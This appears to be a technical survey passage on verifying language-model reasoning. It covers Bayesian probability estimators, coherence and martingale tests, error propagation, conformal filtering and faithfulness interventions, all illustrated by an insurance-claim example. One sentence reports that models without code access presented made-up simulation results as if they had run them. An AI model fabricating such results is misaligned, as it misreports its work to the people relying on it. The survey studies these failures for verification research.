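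To test the estimates, Feng and colleagues took 350 pairs of conditions that supported the same outcome and asked people which condition gave it more support, or whether the two were equal. Each system then gave a probability for each condition separately. BIRD's probabilities matched the human ranking with an F1 of 0.59. Models that stated a probability after chain-of-thought reasoning scored between 0.28 and 0.31, slightly below the 0.33 expected from guessing.

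That is a large improvement in ranking, but a system can put probabilities in the right order and still get their values wrong, for example by giving 70% and 60% where the true figures are 95% and 90%. Better rankings also did little to improve decisions. With Llama 3.1, BIRD chose the right outcome 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points more often than chain of thought on three sets of problems, and with Llama 2 it did worse on two of the three. Both tests left out the cases in which BIRD answered "unknown" because it could not connect the condition with any factor.

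The factors may be as useful to a checker as the final probability. BIRD can pick the most important factor that the file doesn't mention and turn it into a question. In 250 comparisons, people preferred BIRD's questions 52.8% of the time and the model's own 32.8% of the time. For the insurance claim, such a question could be another way to find out when the plumber saw the pipe.

### Sparse factors and dependent factors

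A short list of factors leaves many cases "unknown". A longer list covers more cases, but its factors overlap, so the naive formula counts the same evidence several times. For example, an old stain, mould and soft plaster may all be signs of long-standing damp. In *ANCHOR*, Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems.

The system keeps asking a language model for new factors until it has a large set, then groups them by meaning. Given a case, it finds the closest groups and picks the closest factors within them. It then asks the model several times which of these factors the case supports, counting each answer as a vote. From the supported factors it makes two estimates. One naively assumes that the factors are independent, and the other uses a network in which the model has proposed hidden causes that link related factors. If "long-standing damp" is a hidden cause, the stain,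 the mould and the plaster are evidence for the damp, and only the damp bears directly on whether the leak was sudden, which limits the combined effect of the three. The final probability is a weighted average of the two estimates.

Qiu and colleagues repeated the ranking test with Qwen2.5-72B, this time counting the "unknown" cases.

| Method | F1 | Cases with an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, then a probability | 0.311 | Not applicable |
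| Probability stated directly | 0.470 | Not applicable |
| BIRD | 0.421 | 87.8% |
| BIRD, forced to match at least one factor | 0.526 | 99.99% |
| ANCHOR | 0.606 | 99.95% |

BIRD's lower scores here show how much leaving out the hard cases raised its original result, though the model and some of the test items also differ. ANCHOR was weakest at recognising ties. When people thought that two conditions gave equal support, it scored 0.278, slightly below the forced version of BIRD (0.306).

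Both the grouping and the network of hidden causes contributed to the gain. When the long list of factors was left ungrouped, the score fell from 0.596 to 0.400, which is worse than with BIRD's short list. Removing the network instead lowered the score to 0.506, but with the smaller Qwen2.5-32B the drop was only 0.014. Modelling the dependence may help only when the model is good enough to propose sensible hidden causes.

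ANCHOR also uses a shortcut that can reintroduce double counting. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence given each outcome, but ANCHOR substitutes the model's estimate of the probability of the outcome given the evidence. In the naive formula, this doesn't change the result if the two outcomes are equally common, because the ratio is then the same. But if 60% of leaks are sudden, accurate estimates of the probability that a leak was sudden would be 86% given the damp reading and 82% given the plumber's report. Both estimates already include the base rate, so multiplying their odds, 6 and 4.5, counts it twice and gives 27 to 1, or 96%, instead of the correct 95%. The error is small with two factors but grows with each one added.

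BIRD and ANCHOR produce their own estimates without reading the model's rationale. A checker could compare S4's figure with theirs and investigate any large difference. The difference wouldn't show which figure was wrong, because both systems depend on a language model's judgement for every factor.

### Do models revise probabilities correctly?

Researchers have also tested whether models revise probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. Most of these tests measure a model's general behaviour, so a good result is a reason to expect correct steps but doesn't verify any particular step.

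Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, devised the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. For two rival claims c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they compare two quantities:

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Under Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio should equal the change in the model's log odds. The coefficient is the correlation between these two quantities over 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and earlier conversation. In one example, the two claims are that a speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare and that it is Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". The model never states a probability, so Imran and colleagues calculate each one from how likely the model is to continue a text with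 the words of the claim or the evidence.

They tested models from five families, with up to about 14 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Among the examples they list, the coefficient ranged from 0.477 for a small GPT-2 to 0.743 for the largest Qwen 2.5. It rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a correlation of 0.906. The models were trained only to predict text, so the result may not hold for the much larger and further-trained models that people now use.

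A model can have a high coefficient and still make a serious error. If it always moved exactly half as far as it should on the logarithmic scale, its coefficient would be a perfect 1. Every model moved too little, and even the best moved only about half as far as it should have. A model that moved half as far with S4 would multiply the odds by two instead of four and arrive at 75% instead of 86%.

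Two later studies apply the idea to probabilities that models state. *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for a probability before and after it sees some evidence, then compares the second answer with the probability Bayes' rule gives from the first. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) calculates the coefficient both for stated probabilities and for ones read from inside the model. The two kinds can differ, because Bayes-like answers don't guarantee Bayes-like calculation inside the model, as Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*.

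### Predictable changes of mind

Another test uses the *martingale* condition, under which you shouldn't be able to predict which way you will change your mind. If you expect to be more confident tomorrow, you should raise your confidence now.

The leak example shows why. Before anyone checks for the damp reading, the leak is 60% likely to be sudden. Out of 100 such leaks, 56 give the reading, and 48 of those are sudden, so the probability rises to 86%. The other 44 don't give it, and 12 of those are sudden, so the probability falls to 27%. Weighted by how often each happens, the two probabilities average 0.48 + 0.12, which is 60% again.

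*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies this condition to written reasoning, so its test is the closest of these to checking a rationale. A judge model, GPT-4o, reads a chain of thought and rates how strongly it favours a claim at each stage. The Martingale Score is the slope when the current rating is used to predict the next change in rating, and it should be zero. A positive score means that a model already leaning towards a claim tends to lean further as it writes.

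The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions on scientific papers and 0.103 for debatable opinions. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the score. These are averages per step of reasoning, so the effect can build up in a long chain.

A positive score can have causes other than stubbornness. A model that starts with overly cautious guesses near 50% and then reasons to a justified answer would also move away from the middle in a predictable direction. But such a model should forecast well, and He and colleagues found, in models from 2024 and 2025, that setups with scores further from zero tended to forecast worse. Calculating the score also takes many rationales, so it can show that a model tends to become overconfident as it reasons, but not that it did so in S4.

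Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, test the condition without giving the model any new evidence. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one text, with its earlier answers in view. Under the condition, the probability of each option should stay the same on average. Instead it drifted for about the first five answers, then settled. Starting the text with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. Settling is necessary for the condition to hold but doesn't prove that it does. A checker that asks a model for the same probability several times should therefore use separate chats, because in a single chat the early answers may shift without new evidence.

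A model that breaks the condition may still be reporting its views accurately. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which uses a related test, points out that someone can truthfully report inconsistent beliefs.

### What reasoning and code add

Filbry and colleagues measured how far models' updated probabilities were from the correct ones. In one of their tests, ProteinWorld, a model runs up to six experiments to identify which of eight classes an invented protein belongs to. It receives the starting probabilities and the exact chance of every result, so Bayes' rule gives one correct answer after each experiment. The other test was a game of twenty questions about animals, in which they compared the model's probabilities with those implied by its own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer.

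When they had to answer immediately, all five models did badly on both tests. The final probability they gave the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by a program that chose its own experiments and updated its probabilities exactly. Newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

Three of the models could also reason before answering, which improved their results greatly. Their probabilities on the simpler version of ProteinWorld were almost exact, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the program. In the animal game, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors on ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes, not misunderstandings of Bayes' rule. This is encouraging for checkers, since a program can find such mistakes by recalculating the written step.

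In the harder version, no formula gives the answer, so the model needs to run a simulation. Models that could not run code identified the need for a simulation, but some reported made-up results as if they had run one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

These scores again describe the models, but the made-up simulations are a fault in the written steps. If S4 had read "a simulation of 10,000 leaks gives 86%", the figure would have been right, and a checker using Bayes' rule or any coherence test would have found nothing wrong. The checker would have to ask for the code and run it.

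## Combining the verdicts on a chain of mixed steps

Suppose every step in the insurance rationale has passed its check. The dates and the division in S4 are right, someone has found a better reason than S5 for treating the pipe as a fixture, and S6 follows from the earlier conclusions and the payment rule. The advice to pay could still be wrong, because two of those earlier conclusions are only probable. To say how likely the advice is to be right, we need to know how the doubts about separate steps combine.

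### How doubts add up

The philosopher Ernest Adams, who began working on the logic of uncertain premises in the 1960s, gave the basic result. Let the *uncertainty* of a claim be the probability that it is false. In a valid argument, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. For premises A₁ to Aₙ and a conclusion C,

P(¬C) ≤ P(¬A₁) + … + P(¬Aₙ).

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of each premise's probability of being false, because the sum counts a case more than once if several premises are false in it.

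S4 gives "sudden" a probability of 0.857. If the pipe has a 0.9 probability of being covered, and the date and the payment rule are certain, the uncertainties are 0.143, 0.1 and 0. These add up to 0.243, so the advice to pay has at least a 0.757 probability of being right.

People also combine probabilities by multiplying them or by taking the lowest, the "weakest link". The three rules give different answers for S6:

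| Rule | Probability that all the premises are true | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Add the uncertainties | At least 0.757 | Always, as a lower limit |
| Multiply the probabilities | 0.771 | When the premises are independent |
| Take the weakest link | 0.857 | When the pipe is covered in every case where the leak was sudden |

Among 1,000 similar claims, 143 leaks would be gradual and 100 pipes would not be covered. If no claim has both faults, 243 fail and 757 remain. If the faults are unrelated, about 14 claims have both and about 771 remain. If every uncovered pipe also leaked gradually, 143 fail and 857 remain.

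A checker that doesn't know how the doubts are related should report the lower limit. The weakest-link rule is a poor default because it gives the highest probability of the three rules. (The weakest-link principle for defeasible arguments ranks them without giving probabilities.) The conclusion can also be more probable than all the premises being true together, because the insurer might have to pay for some other reason.

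The choice of rule matters more in long chains. With twenty premises that are each 95% likely, the weakest-link rule gives 95% and multiplication gives 36%, while Adams's lower limit is zero and therefore uninformative. Adams's sum counts each original premise once, even if several steps use it.

Adams's result needs a probability for every premise, but some steps don't supply one. If "sudden" depended only on S3, we would have no figure to add and could say only that the advice stands unless something defeats the plumber's report.

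### Why good steps may not chain

Valid deductions can be chained, because if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. This doesn't hold in general for defeasible steps. For example, Tweety is a penguin, so she is a bird. Birds fly, so she flies. Each step is acceptable by itself, but together they lead from a true premise to a false conclusion.

A chain of steps can lead to a false conclusion even when each step is highly probable. Suppose an island has 1,000 birds, of which 10 are penguins and the rest can fly. The step from "penguin" to "bird" has 100% support and the step from "bird" to "can fly" has 99%, but the probability that a penguin can fly is zero.

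The correct way to combine the steps uses the rule for conditional probabilities twice:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The last factor is the probability that Tweety flies given that she is both a bird and a penguin. The chain went wrong because it used the probability for birds in general.

A checker therefore has to judge a defeasible or probabilistic step against everything known so far. Checking it against only the cited premises, which is right for a deduction, can hide a defeater. Suppose a rationale says that a pipe had dripped for a year, so it leaked, and that most past leaks were sudden, so this one probably was too. A checker given only "it leaked" and the statistic will pass the second step, even though the year of dripping suggests that the leak was gradual.

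### The lottery paradox

Treating any claim that is likely enough as a fact from then on avoids this arithmetic, but it leads to a problem that the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961, now known as the *lottery paradox*. "Sudden" is treated this way in S6.

Suppose we accept any claim that is more than 99% likely. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket is 99.9% likely to lose, so we accept that each one will lose. It follows deductively that no ticket will win, which we know to be false. A higher threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery creates the same problem.

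Adams's result says that the uncertainty of a valid deduction's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. If a thousand premises each have an uncertainty of 0.001, that sum is 1, so the deduction doesn't guarantee any minimum probability for its conclusion.

The same thing happens in S6 on a small scale. With a threshold of 85%, a checker would accept both "sudden" at 85.7% and "covered" at 90%, then mark the advice to pay as proved. If the two are independent, the advice is only 77% likely to be right, so a checker that applied the threshold to the advice itself would reject it.

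Philosophers disagree about the solution. Some deny that a high probability is enough reason to accept a claim, while others deny that we should accept whatever follows from several accepted claims together. A checker can leave this dispute open by keeping each claim's probability and combining the probabilities at the end.

### Following an error through later steps

Doubt about an early step matters most when later steps depend on it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an algebra problem in which a model copies 2/5 as 3/5, makes another mistake in the next line and arrives at 5x = 9x − 20. It then correctly solves this equation to get x = 5. The last step is a valid deduction, but its result is wrong because it starts from a wrong equation, which is an example of *error propagation*.

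REVEAL's annotators would mark the logic of such a step as correct, but You et al. count the step as an error because nobody should rely on its result. A checker needs to record both that the logic is correct and that the result is unreliable, since repairing the last step would not help.

A model judge that reads the whole chain may accept the last step because the previous line supports it. You and colleagues designed a system called ARES to prevent this by leaving doubtful claims out of the premises for later ones. It uses a second model, the *entailment model*, which reads some premises and a claim and scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the premises support the claim. ARES works as follows:

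1. It puts each claim from the original problem into a premise set, with a chosen probability such as 95%.
2. It asks the entailment model to score the first step of the rationale against that set.
3. It adds the step to the set with a probability equal to the score.
4. It does the same for each later step in turn.
5. It repeats the whole run many times and averages the scores for each step.

The average is an estimate of

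τ = Σ E(C(α), H) × Pr[α].

Here α is a list of ones and zeros that records which earlier claims are in the set, C(α) is that set, H is the step and E is the entailment model's score. The sum covers every possible α. For the claims from the problem, if claim i has probability pᵢ of being included, Pr[α] is the product of the terms

pᵢ^αᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ).

The paper prints αᵢ as the second exponent too, which must be a slip. A claim with a 90% chance of being included would then have a probability of 1 of being left out, instead of 0.1. The published procedure draws the claims correctly.

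In one version, the entailment model chooses from seven labels, which ARES converts to numbers. "Very likely" counts as 1, "likely" as 0.8, "neutral" as 0.5 and "unlikely" as 0.2. Suppose the model calls it "likely" that the leak was sudden. It then calls it "very likely" that the insurer should pay if "sudden" is among the premises, and "unlikely" if it isn't. With everything else certain, the two scores are:

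τ(sudden) = 0.8

τ(pay) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

If the model had taken "sudden" for granted, the second score would have been 1, so ARES does carry some of the doubt forward. But 0.84 is higher than the correct probability that the insurer should pay, which is 0.8. When ARES omits "sudden", the entailment model has no information about how the leak began and gives the advice a score of 0.2. That score should be zero, because the policy would exclude a leak that really was gradual. If the model had answered "neutral" instead of "unlikely", the advice would have scored 0.9, well above the premise it depends on.

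### What the ARES guarantee covers

The number of possible premise sets doubles with every claim, so ARES samples them. For m steps, a maximum error of ε and a failure probability of δ, the required number of runs is

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

For 10 steps, an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the number of runs needed is ln(400)/0.02, or about 300. With that many runs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one step's average is off by more than 0.1 to about 0.005. Adding these chances over the 10 steps limits the chance that any average is off by that much to about 0.05, by the same reasoning that gives Adams's limit.

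The guarantee is only that the average over 300 runs is close to what an unlimited number would give, not that the step is true or well supported. If the entailment model gives a bad step a score of 1 every time, the ARES score will be 1 and the guarantee will still hold. You et al. acknowledge that the scores are unreliable when the entailment model is poorly calibrated.

The meaning of the score is also unclear. In an example from You and colleagues, Sarah puts on her running shoes and stretches by the pavement as the sun sets, and the model gives 0.85 to the claim that she is going for an evening run. This is a reasonable degree of support, but they define the score as the probability that the premises *entail* the claim, and the premises don't entail it, because she might be going to a gym. A checker should give a probability close to 0 that the step is a deduction, and close to 1 that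 "she is probably going for a run" is a good step. A single score can't express both of these as well as the degree of support for the claim. ARES also treats a low score as a sign of error, so it could flag a step that correctly gives its conclusion a modest probability.

You et al. tested ARES on four collections of rationales. The table gives macro-F1 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the entailment model. The last column gives the results when the model scored each step with all earlier claims taken as given.

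| Test | ARES | Judge reading the whole chain | Each step, given all earlier claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 64.0 | 64.3 | 59.6 |
| DeltaBench | 70.8 | 38.1 | 69.9 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 63.3 | 53.0 | 42.8 |
| ClaimTrees | 90.3 | 62.8 | 49.1 |

ARES averages 72.1, but much of its lead comes from ClaimTrees, which You and colleagues generated to contain propagated errors. Each problem lists abstract rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". The rationale uses one rule that isn't on the list, so every later step is unsound. In one example, a step used the unlisted rule to derive SG, and the next used a listed rule to derive C6 from SG. The other methods that treated SG as given gave the second step full marks, while ARES gave it zero. On chains of 50 steps, ARES scored at least 89, while the other methods fell to between 30 and 40.

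On PRMBench, a plain model judge matched ARES with GPT-4o-mini and beat it with the small Qwen3-4B, 67.5 to 63.6. With Qwen3-4B, ARES averaged only about 59 across all four tests. You et al. say that propagated errors are less common in naturally occurring rationales and that annotators don't always label them. All the methods did equally well when You et al. inserted errors that no later step used. ARES is therefore most useful for long chains in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

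### Deleting steps until the rest is reliable

With ARES, someone still has to decide what score is good enough. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, use a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to choose a cut-off from past examples, and delete the steps that fall on the wrong side of it. They aim for the remaining text to be free of errors in a chosen share of answers, such as 90%.

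They call a list of claims *coherently factual* if each claim is deducible from the claims before it, the question and a body of accepted knowledge. It isn't enough to delete each bad claim separately, because another claim may need it. If a checker deleted S3 and S4 as too doubtful but kept S6, the advice to pay would have no support for "sudden". Their method deletes S6 as well:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and draws a graph with arrows from each claim to the claims that depend on it.
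2. The model writes five alternative answers to the same question. The fewer of them contain a claim, the higher its risk score.
3. For any given cut-off, the method keeps a claim only if neither it nor any claim it depends on exceeds the cut-off.
4. People label a calibration set of past answers. For each answer, the method finds the lowest risk level at which the text it keeps contains an error.
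5. The method uses those levels to choose a cut-off for new answers.

Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and the target is 90%. The method sets its cut-off just below the tenth-lowest level. A new answer can go wrong only if its level is below the cut-off, which would put it among the lowest 10 of all 100 answers. If the new answer is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it goes wrong is at most 10%.

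That last step assumes *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the 100 answers doesn't affect their probability. The assumption would fail if the insurer calibrated the method on kitchen leaks and then used it on storm damage. The guarantee is also an average over answers, so it doesn't give a 90% probability to any particular rationale. A rationale counts as "free of errors" if it has none by the annotators' standards.

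The lower limit of 90% on the success rate holds even if the graph is bad. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also prove that, with n calibration answers, the success rate is at most 1/(n + 1) above the target, so the method is not much more cautious than necessary. This upper limit requires a suitable graph and an error in every original answer.

A method can meet any target by deleting everything, so the amount it keeps matters too. On competition mathematics, about 90% of the filtered answers were free of errors when the method kept close to 80% of the claims. With a target of 95%, asking the model to complete the filtered answers reduced its error rate from 28% to 10%, while a filter that ignored dependencies reduced it only to 26%. The method didn't suit biographies, where the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, probably because most facts about a life don't depend on one another.

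### Keeping more of the correct steps

At strict targets, filtering by the original risk scores can delete up to 60% of the true claims. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) therefore trains a model to produce better scores. The model combines up to 30 features of a claim, such as how often it recurs in alternative answers, its position in the chain and its connections in the graph. The original algorithm still sets the cut-off, so the guarantee is unchanged.

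On 202 mathematics problems, the method met targets from 92% to 95% with the new scores and kept 60–105% more claims than with the old ones. The paper's headline gain of 141% comes from a target of 97%, which the method narrowly missed. At that target, it kept an average of 1.76 claims per problem, up from 0.73, out of 7.3 in the original answers. At targets of 98% and 99%, it rejected every claim.

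One problem shows why the old scores were too strict. All 12 claims in the answer were correct, but the answer used Vieta's formulas, a less common method that rarely appeared in the model's alternative answers. The old scores kept none of the claims and the new ones kept nine.

The reasons for keeping them are less reassuring. Of the eighth claim's score of 2.66, 0.78 came from its being the eighth claim and 0.82 from its connections in the graph, while only 0.11 came from a judgement that it was coherent with the claims it depended on. Position and connections can help predict which claims are correct, but they give no reason to believe a particular one. For example, a reader learns little about whether S5 is a good analogy from its position as the fifth step.

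### Whether "deducible" survives defeasible steps

Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined because what counts as an obvious step depends on the reader. But they assume that a claim deducible from some information remains deducible when we add more good information. They call this assumption benign. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026), which applies the same approach to science, calls it monotonicity. Defeasible steps such as S3 violate it, because S3's conclusion no longer follows once we add the photograph of the old stain, which is also good information.

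This affects the two limits differently. The upper limit depends on a graph in which adding claims to a bad set never makes it good. Suppose a rationale contains the plumber's report, the stain and the conclusion that the leak was sudden. The stain makes that conclusion doubtful, but adding the fact that an earlier leak caused the stain restores it. Such a graph cannot represent this case, so the method might delete more than necessary.

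The lower limit still holds, because it depends only on exchangeability and the labels, but the labels become a problem. For some of their tests, Rubin-Toles and colleagues had annotators judge whether a claim would be true if all the claims it depended on were true. "Sudden" depends on the plumber's report, not on the stain, so an annotator following this instruction could overlook the stain.

Deleting claims also poses a risk for defeasible steps that it doesn't pose for deductions, because a deleted claim may be an objection to the conclusion. If few alternative answers mention the stain, the method may delete it as risky and keep the plumber's report and "sudden", which would make the remaining text look better supported than the original. To use this method on defeasible steps, annotators would have to judge the remaining claims against the full file, and the graph would need a second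 kind of arrow for objections.

### Scoring traces of different kinds

Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025) try to explicitly combine several kinds of reasoning in *Theorem-of-Thought*. Their system has a model answer each question once by abduction, once by deduction and once by induction. It turns each trace into a graph, scores the graphs and takes the final answer from the highest-scoring one.

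To score a graph, another model decides whether each step entails the next, contradicts it or does neither. These labels give a link a trust score θ of 0.95, 0.10 or 0.60 respectively. The first step starts with a belief of 0.5. If a step has belief p, the next one has belief

pθ / [pθ + (1 − p)(1 − θ)].

In a chain where each step entails the next, belief therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and then to 0.997, although Adams's result shows that doubt should normally accumulate. The formula suits combining independent pieces of evidence about one claim, but each step in a chain makes a different claim. Belief rises even when no step supports the next, from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.69. After a contradiction it drops to 0.10, but a single entailed step brings it back to 0.68, so later steps can largely cancel the penalty for an error they rely on.

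The score for the whole graph is its average belief minus a penalty for uncertainty. This score favours long chains. Four steps that each entail the next have an average belief of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for two, even if the extra steps only restate the claim.

The system assigns one kind to each whole trace, but the kind changes from step to step in the insurance rationale. The system also applies the same entailment test to all three kinds, which puts good abductive steps at a disadvantage, since a wet street doesn't entail rain. Because the test compares pairs of steps, it can't check a step like S6 that needs several premises together.

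The published results measure only the accuracy of final answers, not whether the belief scores identify bad steps. With the small model Mistral-7B, the system was 70% accurate on three-statement logic puzzles, compared with 54% for the best alternative. It had the highest accuracy in five of six difficulty settings according to the text, but in four according to the table.

### Judging single steps and whole chains

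A model judge can also read the whole chain and give one verdict. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) compares this with judging one step at a time. The paper uses "faithfulness" for whether steps follow and whether any are missing, so its tests concern correctness.

Mittal and Arike took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step, and had a model rewrite one step in the middle of each so that it no longer followed. In one test, judges saw the solution up to that step and decided whether the step followed. In the other, they saw the whole solution and had to find the error. The researchers also ran both tests on the original solutions to count false alarms. All figures are percentages.

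| Judge | Bad steps caught | Good steps flagged | Faulty chains flagged | Error located exactly | Flawless chains flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 89.3 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 88.4 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 94.2 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

The judges usually detected that a chain contained an error but were much worse at locating it. They also flagged around half of the chains that had no errors. If one chain in ten were faulty, only about 21% of the chains that o4-mini flagged would contain an error.

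Checking every step separately and rejecting the chain if any step fails could be worse still, because the checker's mistakes add up along a chain, as doubts about premises do. The typical solution had 13 steps. If o4-mini wrongly flagged 10.4% of good steps, independently of one another, it would reject about 76% of flawless chains of that length. Having a second judge review each flagged step would help, as long as it didn't repeat the first judge's mistakes.

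Even a perfect check of the visible steps can miss a gap between them. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate from 0 to 4 how complete the reasoning was. When the most steps were deleted, the judges' average ratings were between 2.9 and 3.3. The reference ratings, which GPT-4.1 gave with access to the full solution, averaged 2.17.

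These rates come from 2025 judges checking mathematics solutions, so they may differ for newer models or other subjects. The errors that o4-mini missed tended to be in steps with fewer mathematical symbols. This is discouraging for mixed rationales, since a rationale about an insurance claim, for example, is mostly prose.

### Right answers and good reasoning

As the perimeter example showed, a right answer can come from bad reasoning. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, found this often enough to include "right conclusion from false premises" in their list of errors. A later study of human-rights cases measures how closely the correctness of the answer is related to the quality of the reasoning.

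In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to predict whether the court found a violation and explain why. The court's test has four steps: whether the state interfered with the right, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Three law students rated how comprehensively the model handled each step, compared with the court's judgment.

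With no guidance on the test, the average rating was 3.95 out of 5 and the model predicted 82% of the outcomes correctly. An expert's description of the four steps raised the rating to 4.45, but the model made one fewer correct prediction, for an accuracy of 77%. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77%. Across the rated explanations, the correlation between rating and correct prediction was only 0.08. Explanations with correct predictions averaged 4.27, and those with wrong predictions averaged 4.20.

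This is weak evidence that accuracy and explanation quality are unrelated in general. The model got only a few cases wrong, most ratings were near the top of the scale, and the students' agreement beyond chance was just 0.09, so a real connection could easily have failed to appear in their ratings. But accuracy clearly didn't show which explanations were better.

Three model judges agreed with one another (0.41) more than the students did, but their ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. A checker shouldn't count agreement between such judges as independent confirmation, because they may make the same mistakes.

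In one case, about printed material sent to a Turkish prisoner, the model wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" finding the interference unlawful. Under the human-rights court's test, an unlawful interference is already a violation, but the model went on to the remaining steps without drawing that conclusion. It had also relied on a lower court's ruling, which Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned. The human-rights court found the interference lawful and proportionate.

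## Testing whether the stated steps produced the answer

Even if every step in the insurance rationale is correct, the model may have based its advice on the claims manager's remark instead. To find out whether the model used the steps, we have to change them and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing a step on purpose

An answer *causally depends* on a step if changing the step, while leaving the query and the earlier steps alone, changes how likely the model is to give that answer. Researchers make the change in four main ways:

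| Intervention | What the tester does to S4 | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes S4 and keeps the other steps | Whether the model needs S4 when it has the rest |
| Corruption | Writes a wrong figure into S4 | Whether the error reaches the answer |
| Truncation | Stops the rationale just before S4 and asks for the answer | Whether the model had already settled on its answer |
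| Resampling | Has the model finish the rationale many times from just before S4, and many times from just after it | How much writing S4 changed the likely answer |

The tester also has to decide whether the later steps should change when an earlier one is corrupted. If S4 now gives 40% but S6 still reads "the leak was sudden", the model may base its answer on S6. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) therefore lets the later steps adapt to the corrupted one and tests whether the model still reaches the correct answer. A test of faithfulness should instead compare the new answer with the model's original one, whether or not the original was correct.

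For truncation, *LIFT* (2025) uses this measure, where q is the query, a is the answer and s₁ to sₙ are the steps:

log P(a | q, s₁, …, sₙ) − log P(a | q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

A result near zero means the answer was about as likely before step i as at the end. The measure covers step i and everything after it, so it can't isolate the effect of one step.

### Two claims with one name

Researchers use "faithfulness" both for whether S6 follows from the earlier steps, which depends on what the sentences mean, and for whether S3 influenced the answer, which depends on how the program behaves. Only the second is relevant to whether the steps produced the answer.

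A step can influence an answer without supporting it. For example, a statement in the rationale that the customer had held the policy for twenty years might make the model more likely to advise payment, though how long they had held it has nothing to do with how the pipe failed.

Conversely, a step can be logically necessary and still have no effect when measured by resampling, as Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. Suppose a model has to evaluate "(true and false) or false", and first writes that "true and false" is false. If it had written "true" instead, its final answer would probably have been wrong, so corrupting the step would show that it matters. But a strong model gets this step right almost every time, so restarting it just before the step leads to the same answer as restarting it just after, and resampling shows no effect. The two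 results are compatible because the answer depended on what the step said, but writing the step did not change what the model was going to answer.

### The first tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, collecting 100 rationales for each question. They cut each rationale off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer each time. In a separate test, another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.

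One question was what percentage of people own at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly answered 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The answer therefore depended on the altered sentence.

The table shows five of the eight sets. A dependence score is 0 if the answer never changed, no matter where the cut or mistake came, and is higher the more often the answer changed.

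| Questions | Dependence: cutting short | Dependence: adding mistakes | Accuracy without steps (%) | Accuracy with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model could answer nearly all the school science questions without any steps, which probably explains why its answers hardly depended on them. But steps can influence an answer without improving it. Answers to LogiQA questions depended on the steps second most of all eight sets, although the steps raised accuracy by only one point.

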